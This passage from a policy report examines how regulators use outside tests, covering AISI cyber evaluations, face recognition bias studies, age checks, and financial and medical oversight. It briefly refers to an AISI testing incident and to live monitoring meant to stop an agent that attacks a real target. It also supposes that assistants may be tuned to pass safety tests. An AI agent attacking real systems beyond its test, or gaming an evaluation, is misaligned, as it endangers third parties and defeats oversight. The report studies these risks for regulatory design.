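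The AI Security Institute's own tests have become outdated at a similar rate. Models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to more than 40%. In 2026 models completed the simulated networks "The Last Ones", "Cooling Tower" and "Zero Energy", all within about eight months, which is less time than Amazon's encryption module waited for its review to begin.

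A saturated test can still be useful in a rule. If a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can finish "The Last Ones", the test identifies models with the dangerous skill, even though several now finish it every time. It is no longer useful for comparing models or warning of the next danger. If nearly every new model crosses the threshold, the regulator has to decide whether the same safeguards make sense for all of them, and it will need a harder test to tell them apart.

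A safety test is different, because assistants are supposed to score near the maximum. If every gas assistant passes, the suppliers may have made them safe, or they may have tuned them to the test. The testing body can find out which by running 300 new cases. If an assistant that passed every old case fails nine of the new ones, its old score overstated how safe it was.

Testing bodies should have a harder test ready before the current one saturates. AISI did this with Zero Energy, but preparing tests early takes specialists and money. A rule can stay current longer if it describes the skill, such as taking over a weakly defended company network without human help, and a separate list names the tests that demonstrate it. The testing body can then replace a test on the list without changing the legal duty.

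### AISI's proposals for best practice

In its October 2026 paper on technical best practice, AISI raises the same concern about how developers work. It argues that recent progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems" and proposes that developers, governments and technical authorities, including its American counterpart, work out new voluntary practices and controls for the most urgent problems.

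AISI's response to its own testing incident is one example of what such practices might look like. AISI tightened internet controls, added live monitoring, and reconsidered how it designs tests and the environments they run in. Each of these changes could become a standard with a measurable requirement, such as how quickly a monitor must stop an agent that attacks a real target.

The international network of testing institutes has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It finished its first best-practice document in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If members test in similar ways, a regulator in one country can make better use of results from another.

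Starting with voluntary practice avoids the problem OSHA had, because the participants can revise the practice without a new law. Voluntary practice also gives developers a lot of influence over the content. They may accept live monitoring, which protects their own systems, but resist a practice that would delay a launch by a month. AISI could reduce this influence by publishing the proposals that developers reject and the developers' reasons, so that a legislature could decide whether to impose those proposals anyway.

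A regulator also needs a dated, written version of a practice before it can ask firms to follow it, and a way to check that they do. The Cabinet Office plans to support AI verification (methods for checking claims about how a system was developed and tested) but has not yet given details.

### When the testing body changes

A testing body can change faster than the rules that rely on it. The simplest problem is a change of name. The American centre has had three names, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If a rule accepts tests "from members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", a developer's lawyer might argue that no tests now qualify, because the network no longer has that name. Drafters can avoid this by adding "or its successor", giving the cited document's title,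 edition and date, and keeping a public copy on the regulator's website.

A change of mandate is harder to notice. AISI's early priorities included bias, but the examples it now gives of its research do not. Suppose a lending regulator had relied on an AISI bias test from 2024. The test would still be online with a government logo, but nobody would be updating it as models changed. The regulator should give each outside test an expiry date. When a test expires, the regulator should have to renew it, replace it or explain why it still works.

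A new government can also leave a testing body without the staff to do its job. OSHA requires employers who provide respirators to choose ones that NIOSH has certified. In April 2025 the US health department sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff, though it later reversed many of the cuts. If nobody had remained to certify respirators, a manufacturer could not have sold a better one for those workplaces, even if OSHA had kept copies of NIOSH's test documents.

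Regulators can protect themselves by naming a second testing body in advance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like AISI in ten other countries. AISI and the American centre have already run a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so some of these organisations can use a common method. But the second body must have its own access to models, or one developer's refusal could stop both bodies from testing.

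### Fixed and automatic references

A legislature or regulator that names an outside test has to decide whether a new edition takes effect automatically. With a *fixed reference*, the law names one edition, such as "the gas test, edition 2, March 2027", and later editions have no legal effect until somebody amends the law. With an *automatic reference*, the law names the test "as amended from time to time", so edition 3 becomes binding when the testing body publishes it.

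Fixed references give firms certainty and give the legislature or regulator a chance to read the text before adopting it. The legal objection is that a firm can break the law by using a better test. If a rule cites edition 2 and edition 3 corrects a serious mistake in it, a supplier that follows edition 3 may be in breach. The supplier could argue that enforcing edition 2 is arbitrary or disproportionate, but only after the regulator had accused it. OSHA, which has outdated references in its own rules, treats the breach as trivial and imposes no penalty when an employer follows a newer edition of an industry standard that protects workers at least as well. This helps employers who use the newer edition but doesn't require others to adopt it.

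A rule with a fixed reference can also fall behind because another body is slow to update the standard it cites. FIPS 140-3 relies on the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, although a newer edition came out in 2025. A product that met the new edition in 2026 would still have to meet the old one to get an American certificate.

Automatic references keep up better, but they face a more serious legal objection because they let an outside body change people's duties without a vote or consultation. Some American state courts have struck down laws that adopted future editions of outside standards, ruling that they unlawfully transferred legislative power. American federal regulations can incorporate only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. In Britain, ministers generally need express permission in an Act of Parliament before their regulations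 can refer to future versions of an outside document. Firms can also object that they lack fair notice, since a supplier could comply one day and break the law the next because a laboratory had published a new file.

Regulators can reduce both problems by letting updates take effect automatically after a delay. Under the gas rule, the testing body could publish edition 3 with its evidence and a comparison of scores. The new edition would take effect after six months unless the regulator blocked it, and any supplier could object during that time. The 1% limit would stay in the regulator's own rule. American federal regulators would probably have to approve each edition themselves, so they would need to set aside staff for that work every year.

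Six months is too long if the test has a dangerous flaw. Suppose engineers discover that edition 2 counts "open a window and wait" as safe advice for a suspected gas leak. The regulator should be able to suspend that part of the test the same day and tell suppliers what to do instead. It should then have to confirm the change through the normal procedure within a fixed period, so that emergency corrections are not used to avoid consultation.

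## Face recognition and age checks

Public laboratories have tested face recognition for more than twenty years, much longer than they have tested general AI models. Police forces, ministers, regulators and judges have had to decide how to respond to the errors those tests found, or to a failure to look for such errors.

### How NIST tests the software

Developers, most of them commercial suppliers, voluntarily send NIST prototypes from their research laboratories. They submit these as compiled programs, which NIST can run without learning how they work. NIST runs each program on photographs the developers never see and publishes the results with the developers' names.

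Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives a score for how similar the faces are. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats them as the same person. A *false match* links photographs of two different people, and a *false non-match* fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy, according to slides by NIST's Patrick Grother.

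To compare groups, NIST sets each program's threshold so that three in 100,000 pairs of different people match falsely overall. It then measures the false match rate separately for 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the ratio between the worst and best groups' rates for each program, in a table last updated in March 2025. Poor lighting or a badly placed camera can cause false non-matches. False match rates vary between groups even when the photographs are good, possibly because the developer trained the program on too few faces from some groups.

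In 2019 NIST found differences in accuracy between demographic groups in most of the face recognition programs it tested, according to its announcement, reposted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex* (2019). False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. NIST wrote the study for policymakers as well as developers, but it did not set a pass mark.

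A police force cannot simply adopt NIST's threshold. A passport gate compares each traveller with one photograph, so a false match rate of three in 100,000 may be acceptable. At the same rate, a search of 19 million photographs would return about 570 wrong people. The real number would be lower, because NIST measures the rate on pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region, who are easier to confuse than random pairs. But a search still needs a much stricter threshold than a gate.

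### What the Bridges judgment required

South Wales Police began testing live face recognition in 2017. The system compared faces from a street camera with a watchlist and deleted images that did not match, according to the press summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Cardiff resident Ed Bridges challenged the trial and won on appeal.

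One of his successful grounds was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes. There was no evidence that the software was biased, but the force lost on this ground because it had not taken reasonable steps to check, as the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit explained in *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020). According to the Law Gazette, the force breached the duty both before and while it used the system.

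The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges accepted that it might want to keep them secret, but said the force still had to satisfy itself about bias, directly or through independent verification. The force argued that an officer checked every match. The judges did not think this was enough, because people also make mistakes when recognising faces.

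The barrister James Goudie (2020) noted in *PSED* that the duty concerns process, not outcome. A force must investigate bias and take the findings seriously, but the judgment did not set a maximum difference between groups or specify a test. It gave police a legal reason to commission tests and left them to decide what to do with the results.

### The 2023 study of live recognition

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's tests that their software, made by the Japanese company NEC, was accurate. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to find out how it performed in the street.

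Mansfield (2023) describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. In the summer of 2022, about 400 volunteers, who were actors and police cadets, walked past the cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL later replayed the video against a list of 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. For tests of how often the system recognised the volunteers, it added their photographs to the list.

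| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | Walks that caused a false match | Volunteers falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | None |
| 0.60, with adjusted face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 4 Asian, 3 Black, 0 white |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 Asian, 22 Black, 3 white |

A real watchlist is much shorter, so false matches are rarer. For a list of 10,000 people and a threshold of 0.60, Mansfield estimated one false alert for every 6,000 people who passed the camera. At a threshold of 0.56, the imbalance between groups was statistically significant, and Mansfield recommended setting it at 0.60 or above where possible.

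Mansfield judged the system equitable at 0.60 because the differences there were not statistically significant, which is weaker than showing that there are none. None of the seven people falsely matched at 0.60 was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If everyone had run the same risk, the chance of this would have been about 1.5%. This calculation proves little, because striking patterns are easy to find after seeing the results, but it is a good reason to test more people. The system also recognised Black women 83% of the time, compared with 90% for everyone else, a difference that just missed NPL's cut-off for significance.

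The Metropolitan Police said NPL's results had given it the confidence to resume live recognition after a pause, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Parliament's research office, POST, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, at the 0.60 threshold, were correct. The false alert rate was 0.0003% of faces, more than 50 times lower than Mansfield's estimate for a list of 10,000, so the test did not understate false alerts. The system's recognition rate is harder to check in the street, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

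Other forces use different software. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police paused its live system after finding possible accuracy and bias risks. The ICO wants every force to test routinely for bias, including bias caused by who is on the watchlist. But Essex Police says in *LFR understanding the results* (2026) that it does not normally collect demographic data on its watchlists. Mansfield's study showed that the list's composition affects who is falsely matched, so laboratory tests of the software cannot replace that data.

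### The software behind the police database

Police also search for faces after a crime, using pictures from security cameras, phones or social media. They compare these with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software comes from the German company Cognitec.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL)'s *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software that used the volunteers' photographs from 2022 and about 180,000 custody photographs. NPL ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not, so any match above the threshold in the second group was false.

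| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all searches | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the collection was almost 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then found 98% of the Asian people in the collection, compared with 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

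A false match mainly affects someone in the database who looks like the suspect. NPL estimated who would be falsely matched if the searches reflected arrest figures. Black women account for about 1% of arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 9% of the false top matches. The real proportion could differ, because NPL's collection had equal numbers from each group and the police database does not. The police database is also about 100 times larger, which gives each search many more chances of a false match at the same threshold.

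The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council would not disclose the threshold that police use, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office said that at the police setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman whose photo is not in the database gives a false match. The Home Office said the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

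### What the police and the Home Office did

The Home Office had NPL's first findings in March 2024 and its final report in April 2025, as the minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026). Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the public in December 2025.

Police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and raised the threshold, Wilding and Boffey report. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs restored the old threshold a month after the increase. The chiefs' lead for the database said the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public, according to DESIblitz. Police also reissued their training and guidance.

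It is hard to tell how much useful evidence the higher threshold removed. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the right matches, while police lost three quarters of their possible matches, many of which may have been false. But NPL used mostly clear photographs, and blurred security camera images can get low scores even when the match is right. To find out, the police would have had to check a sample of the lost matches against case outcomes, which would have been more useful than counting leads.

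The ICO learned of the bias in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the department, and asked for urgent clarity. It has since audited several police forces. In August 2026 it called on forces to follow its recommendations, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*.

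The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, said police had begun using the technology without adequate safeguards. The Home Office said a trained operator and an investigator both review any match. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. A year earlier, the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

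The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. This kind of human error, which the Bridges judges had warned about, weakens the Home Office's defence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

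The test influenced what the Home Office bought. The department compared bidders' accuracy in its own test environment and chose software from the French company Idemia for a new national service. NPL then tested the software, and a second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says the results will inform its settings. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, NPL found that the software made every correct match and no false ones, for all groups, across a range of thresholds. The Home Office expected to start using the software in 2026. Police forces can now get it from 2027, nearly three years after NPL first reported the bias in the old software.

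On 4 November 2026 the government promised to require independent bias testing of any such technology used by law enforcement. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The announcement gives no pass mark, so a force could commission a test, find a large difference between groups and keep using the technology, much as police did in 2024.

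### Rite Aid and the duty to test

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition without first testing the software. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used the software in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In a complaint filed in December 2023, the FTC alleged that staff followed, searched or accused customers because of false matches, which were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

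According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it or ask its suppliers whether anyone else had. It added low-quality pictures to its watchlist, trained staff poorly and did not track how often matches were false. The FTC treated these failures as an unfair business practice under a general consumer protection law, so it did not need a special rule on face recognition.

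Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. The order barred it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any software built from them. If it later uses a similar system, it must assess and test for the risks, and stop using the system if it cannot control them.

The FTC relied mainly on Rite Aid's own conduct and alerts, including matches to people first recorded thousands of miles away, rather than on public test results. NIST's 2019 study could help show that a retailer should have known about the risk of bias, but it came out only months before Rite Aid stopped using the system. A good NIST score would have been a weak defence because it would not have covered Rite Aid's blurry pictures or untrained staff.

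### Estimating a person's age

Age estimation means guessing a person's age from a photograph without identifying them. In May 2024, NIST published its first age estimation results in a decade, covering six programs. On a shared set of visa photographs, the average error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Errors were almost always larger for women than for men.

An age check with an average error of three years can keep most ten-year-olds off a site for adults, but the error is a serious problem when the limit is 16. A site can compensate by asking for other proof of age from anyone who looks younger than, say, 19. Fewer under-16s get through, but many people aged 16 to 18 have to produce a document they may not have. As with the threshold in face recognition, somebody has to decide which mistake is worse.

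Australia's parliament passed a law in late 2024 that requires social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government commissioned a trial of age-check technology from the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification company, which examined more than 60 products from 48 suppliers and published its final report in September 2025.

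The trial concluded that age checks could be private, robust and effective, but that no single method suited every case. The face-based results for ages near 16, which mattered most, were much less encouraging. Face-based estimates were about 92% accurate for people aged 18 or over, but less reliable within two or three years of 16. Australia's public broadcaster reported that in early tests on school pupils, the estimates were within 18 months of the true age in 85% of cases. An 18-month error could let in a child of fourteen and a half.

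The eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the law, drew on the trial in guidance published two weeks after the final report. She told platforms that asking users for their age was not enough, and encouraged them to combine several methods and to let people challenge mistakes. She did not require a particular product or set a minimum accuracy. This was sensible because the trial had found no single best method, but it left platforms with no numerical standard for "reasonable steps".

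The duty took effect on 10 December 2025. By mid-January, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s, according to the Commissioner. This shows that the law changed what companies did, but not how many children kept an account or opened another, or how many people over 16 lost theirs by mistake. To judge the accuracy of the checks, the Commissioner would need each platform's error rates near the age limit, measured on its own users.

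### From the laboratory to the street

Critics object that NIST tests whatever the suppliers choose to send, so a buyer learns little about the system it will use. For example, when NPL tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which the police database used, the company was already selling version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. A good result for a new prototype would not have shown the police how their older software performed. Inspectors also found officers searching with blurred pictures and pictures that contained several faces.

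NIST's tests are still useful for ruling out weak suppliers, which is roughly how the two forces used them before they turned to NPL. NPL came closer to field conditions by testing the installed version and, in the live study, using real street cameras. But it deliberately left out the officers who review the matches, so its results cannot show how many false matches those officers catch.

Test results had the most influence when the organisation that commissioned the test already had a decision to make. The Metropolitan Police was deciding whether to resume live facial recognition, and the Home Office was buying new software. The results had much less influence when acting on them meant giving up leads. In that case the police could overrule the finding themselves, and the ICO could not object because nobody had told it.

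Bridges and Rite Aid show that the law can punish an organisation for not checking, but it is less clear what happens to one that checks, finds a problem and carries on. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has asked the Home Office to consider how to keep regulators promptly informed of such research. The planned law could require NPL to send its findings to the ICO and the new watchdog on the day it sends them to the Home Office. It could also require police to publish their threshold, and their reasons whenever they lower it.

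## Financial and medical regulation

No regulator knew about the bias, so police forces could go back to a threshold that produced more false matches. Banks and medical device makers have less freedom because they usually need an authority's permission to do business or sell their products, and the authority can withdraw it. Financial supervisors mostly hold this power in reserve, and firms take their guidance seriously because of it. Medical regulators use it directly when they decide which products may go on sale.

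### Why firms follow guidance

Supervisory guidance is not law, but the regulator that writes it also supervises the banks it applies to. In Britain, the PRA authorises banks and reviews them regularly, so its staff can ask a board at the next review why it ignored the guidance. If the answer is poor, they can order a report from an outside expert, normally at the bank's expense, or limit the bank's business until it fixes the problem. These powers come from general financial law, so the PRA can use them without a statute on AI.

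The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, says that a firm that departs from its guidelines commits no offence and faces no penalty. But MAS may count the departure against the firm when rating how risky it is.

Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found five instruments on general-purpose AI in finance, containing 21 provisions. None creates a statutory duty, but the researchers coded 15 of the provisions as *enforceable soft law*, meaning recommendations from a body with enforcement powers. Those 15 are more than a quarter of all the enforceable soft law in the mapping.

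| Jurisdiction | Existing powers behind the document | Any enforceable soft law? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Rules against money laundering and terrorist financing | Yes |
| Korea | Ordinary supervision of financial firms | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Consumer protection | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Operational resilience | Yes |
| India | Ordinary supervision of financial firms | No, because an advisory committee wrote it |

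The legal basis differs a good deal, so Schwab and colleagues think the force comes from the relationship between the supervisor and the firm. An expert told them of a similar case outside finance, in Chile, where the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

The coding shows that the body that issued a recommendation could punish a firm, but not that any firm changed its behaviour. The British entry is the joint statement of May 2026, which says it is not intended to introduce new expectations. The finance group includes nothing from Singapore, although MAS has published principles on AI since 2018, probably because the mapping covers only documents that deal with general-purpose models.

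### Duties that wait for an old trigger

A regulator that relies on existing powers is also bound by their limits, above all in incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues warn that even a very harmful AI failure may not have to be reported if it doesn't leak personal data, interrupt a service or produce a suspicious transaction.

Suppose a bank's AI assistant wrongly tells customers in arrears that they cannot have a payment break. The assistant stays online, leaks no data and moves no money, so thousands of people could lose help they were entitled to without anyone breaching a rule about fraud or outages. A British bank has a wider duty to tell its regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know, but it would first have to notice the fault and decide that it was serious enough to report.

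Regulators can change what triggers a report while keeping the existing reporting channel. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Korea's financial supervisor asks firms to report immediately if an AI incident that could spread through the financial system has happened or may happen. The Korean guidelines cover near misses, which almost no other rule in the mapping does, but they are voluntary and set no consequence for failing to report.

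Borrowing financial resilience rules also has advantages. They require firms to group related incidents to find a common cause, and to set limits on how much disruption they will tolerate. Schwab and colleagues found neither requirement in any AI instrument they mapped. But each firm still reports only on itself. If ten banks used the same model and it misled customers in arrears at all of them, no body in the twenty jurisdictions would be responsible for combining the ten reports.

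### What the British statement asked for

In their joint statement of 15 May 2026, published by the FCA, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury called for more than faster software fixes. They told boards and senior managers to understand frontier AI well enough to set strategy, and to reflect the threat in their spending. Firms were to give particular attention to old systems that suppliers no longer support, control who could get into their networks, and consider whether they had suitable insurance. They were also to consider automated defences that could keep pace with an AI attacker.

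The statement referred firms to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority, for technical detail. The Bank's version, reproduced in regalert.today's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026), lists NCSC guides, including one on preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave" and one with ten questions to ask before using AI to look for weaknesses.

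The regulators do not name AISI in the statement, but they assert that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, faster and at lower cost. AISI's cyber tests examine this kind of claim. AISI was also in contact with the sector at the time. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, co-chaired by the Bank and UK Finance, brought firms, the NCSC and AISI together in May to discuss frontier models. The tests probably influenced the statement, but the regulators' published use of them is clearer from July, when Bailey cited one.

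Central bankers elsewhere use the same results. A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes AISI's 95 hacking tasks in four levels of difficulty and reports a 68.6% pass rate for Mythos at the expert level. AISI's first account of Mythos Preview reported 73%. A different version, budget or set of tasks could explain the gap.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, endorsed the statement in June. But according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee also thought that patching could itself become a source of systemic risk, because hurried changes cause errors and outages. A bank that installs every fix within hours may take down its own payment system. AISI's tests can measure how fast an attacker works, but not how fast a bank can safely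 change its software.

In September an FCA review found that firms were using AI to find cyber flaws faster than they could fix them, according to MLex's *Financial firms struggle to address AI-discovered cyber flaws, UK FCA says* (2026). The largest firms can share information in a forum that the Bank of England launched in July with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* says that the articles from these meetings add no regulatory expectations, and MLex reports much the same about the FCA's review.

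### Practices outside the consultation

The regulators gave their most specific advice in November, in a set of "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. They say that attackers with advanced AI can exploit a weakness within hours or days, compared with weeks or months before, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). They therefore advise firms to monitor for flaws continuously instead of periodically, starting with internet-facing systems. They encourage *hot patching*, which repairs software automatically without interrupting the service. They also warn firms to check their own AI tools' findings, because a tool can give different answers when it assesses the same system twice.

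These practices are not part of the regulators' formal expectations, and they are not open to consultation. The consultation covers the draft cyber guidance published alongside them, which explains banks' binding resilience rules.

The advantage is speed. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that the response "shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked what good cyber resilience looks like. Firms seem to be paying attention, since 64% of those surveyed by the Bank and FCA said finding and patching weaknesses had gained the most management attention because of frontier AI.

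The danger is that supervisors start using the practices as a checklist. If every bank that patches weekly has to justify doing so at its next review, continuous monitoring will have become a requirement without any consultation. The regulators could prevent this by telling supervisors to ask about results, such as how long a serious weakness stays open, and to accept any method that achieves good ones.

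Guidance may also be the wrong tool for some problems. In June the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. The cybersecurity news site teiss reported this as her first signal that AI agents may need their own rules.

### Live testing at the FCA

While AISI tests what an attacker could do to a bank, the FCA's AI Live Testing examines how a bank's own AI affects customers. The FCA proposed the scheme in April 2025 and opened applications that July. *FS25/5* (2025), the FCA's response to comments on the proposal, sets out plans for two groups of about five to ten firms each.

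The first group had seven members, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. They brought tools for helping people deal with debts, giving financial advice, guiding spending and saving, and handling complaints. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* reports that the scheme examines a firm's governance, evaluation methods and monitoring once the tool is live. FCA specialists advise on the rules, and Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, gives technical help.

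Barclays, Experian, Lloyds and UBS are in the second group, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026). The second group began testing in April 2026 and will finish at the end of the year. The FCA will publish an evaluation of the scheme in the first quarter of 2027.

The firm brings a product and a use for it, and the FCA learns how the firm tests them. For a debt-advice tool, the bank and the FCA might discuss how many conversations staff should check each week and what would make the bank switch the tool off. The FCA has published no common test or pass mark for the scheme, so a firm cannot use its participation to prove that its product is safe. A common test would be hard to write because the products vary widely, from debt-advice tools to complaints systems.

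Firms that volunteer to test their AI alongside the regulator are likely to be more careful than average, and at most around twenty can take part out of the tens of thousands that the FCA oversees. The scheme could easily miss the worst practice in the market. Ordinary supervision covers more firms. The FCA has detected AI failings at more than 200 firms, and lawyers expect it to respond through supervision and enforcement, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

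LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the FCA's October examples of good and poor practice as help with applying the existing framework to AI. Once the FCA has published an example of poor practice, a firm that does the same thing will find it harder to argue that it could not have known better, which is probably the scheme's main legal effect.

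### Singapore's public toolkits and its financial regulator

Singapore has offered companies free testing software for longer than almost any other government. Its digital agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched AI Verify in 2022 and made the code public in 2023. The toolkit's software tests measure how fair, robust and explainable a model is, and its process checks cover what the company has done about matters such as human oversight. A company runs AI Verify on its own computers and gets a report but no certificate. The toolkit does not set an ethical standard for companies to meet.

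The first version suited models that sort cases or predict numbers, such as a credit score. For language models, IMDA and its partners released Project Moonshot in 2024, which runs benchmarks and helps people attack a model with difficult prompts. The Starter Kit then shifted the focus of testing from the model to the application built on it. A 2025 draft focused on four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and prompts designed to make the system misbehave. The 2026 Starter Kit is not binding, and Schwab and colleagues recorded only one other instrument that refers to it.

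MAS had started earlier and separately, publishing principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018 for financial firms that use AI and data analytics. From 2019 it worked with banks, insurers and technology companies on Veritas, a project to turn those principles into measurements. The first methods covered credit scoring and marketing. A later project with the industry, MindForge, dealt with generative AI. In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, judge how much each use matters, and test and monitor it accordingly, using tools of their choice.

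MAS built its own tools instead of adopting the public ones. Most of the borrowing has been from MAS, as the foundation that maintains AI Verify has added MAS's Veritas tests to its software. A bank in Singapore can use AI Verify or Moonshot to produce evidence for MAS, but MAS does not treat either one as the standard for whether the bank has done enough.

Lenders face specific questions about fairness that may justify what looks like duplicated work. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 800 from the first group and 600 from the second would repay. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. It would fail a fairness test that requires equal approval rates overall, but pass one that requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. A general toolkit can calculate both measures,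 but which one a lender should meet is a question of credit policy. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has the authority to settle that question or to make each bank justify its choice.

Prabhakar and colleagues describe Singapore's approach as coordination and guidance for industry. In finance, a supervisor backs the guidance, whereas a retailer tests its chatbot with the Starter Kit by choice or because a customer asked.

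### How the FDA adopts a test

A medical regulator can require evidence before a product reaches anyone. The FDA, the American regulator, has two ways of telling device makers in advance which methods it will accept.

The first is *recognition*. Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a technical standard, and the agency may accept all of it, part of it or none. A maker can then declare that its device meets the recognised standard and submit less data on the points the standard covers. Using the standard remains voluntary, but a maker that prefers another method has to persuade the FDA that it works, so recognition mainly saves makers time and argument.

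Several recognised standards for devices or software in general also apply to AI devices. ISO 14971 covers risk management, and IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. TIR34971, a guide from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. Like the EU's EN 18286, these documents describe how a company should work, so a company that follows all three must still run its own study to show, for example, that its software finds enough tumours.

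The second way is *qualification*. Under its Medical Device Development Tools programme, the FDA examines a measuring method and decides whether device makers can rely on it for a stated purpose. The method might be a patient questionnaire, a biological measurement or a laboratory model. Once the FDA has qualified a method, any device maker can use it for that purpose without proving again that it works.

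In May 2024 the FDA qualified an Apple Watch software feature that estimates how much of the time a person's heart is in atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Researchers can use the feature in trials of devices that treat the condition by destroying small areas of heart tissue, to measure whether the devices work. The qualification does not cover diagnosis or give makers of diagnostic AI a method for testing their products.

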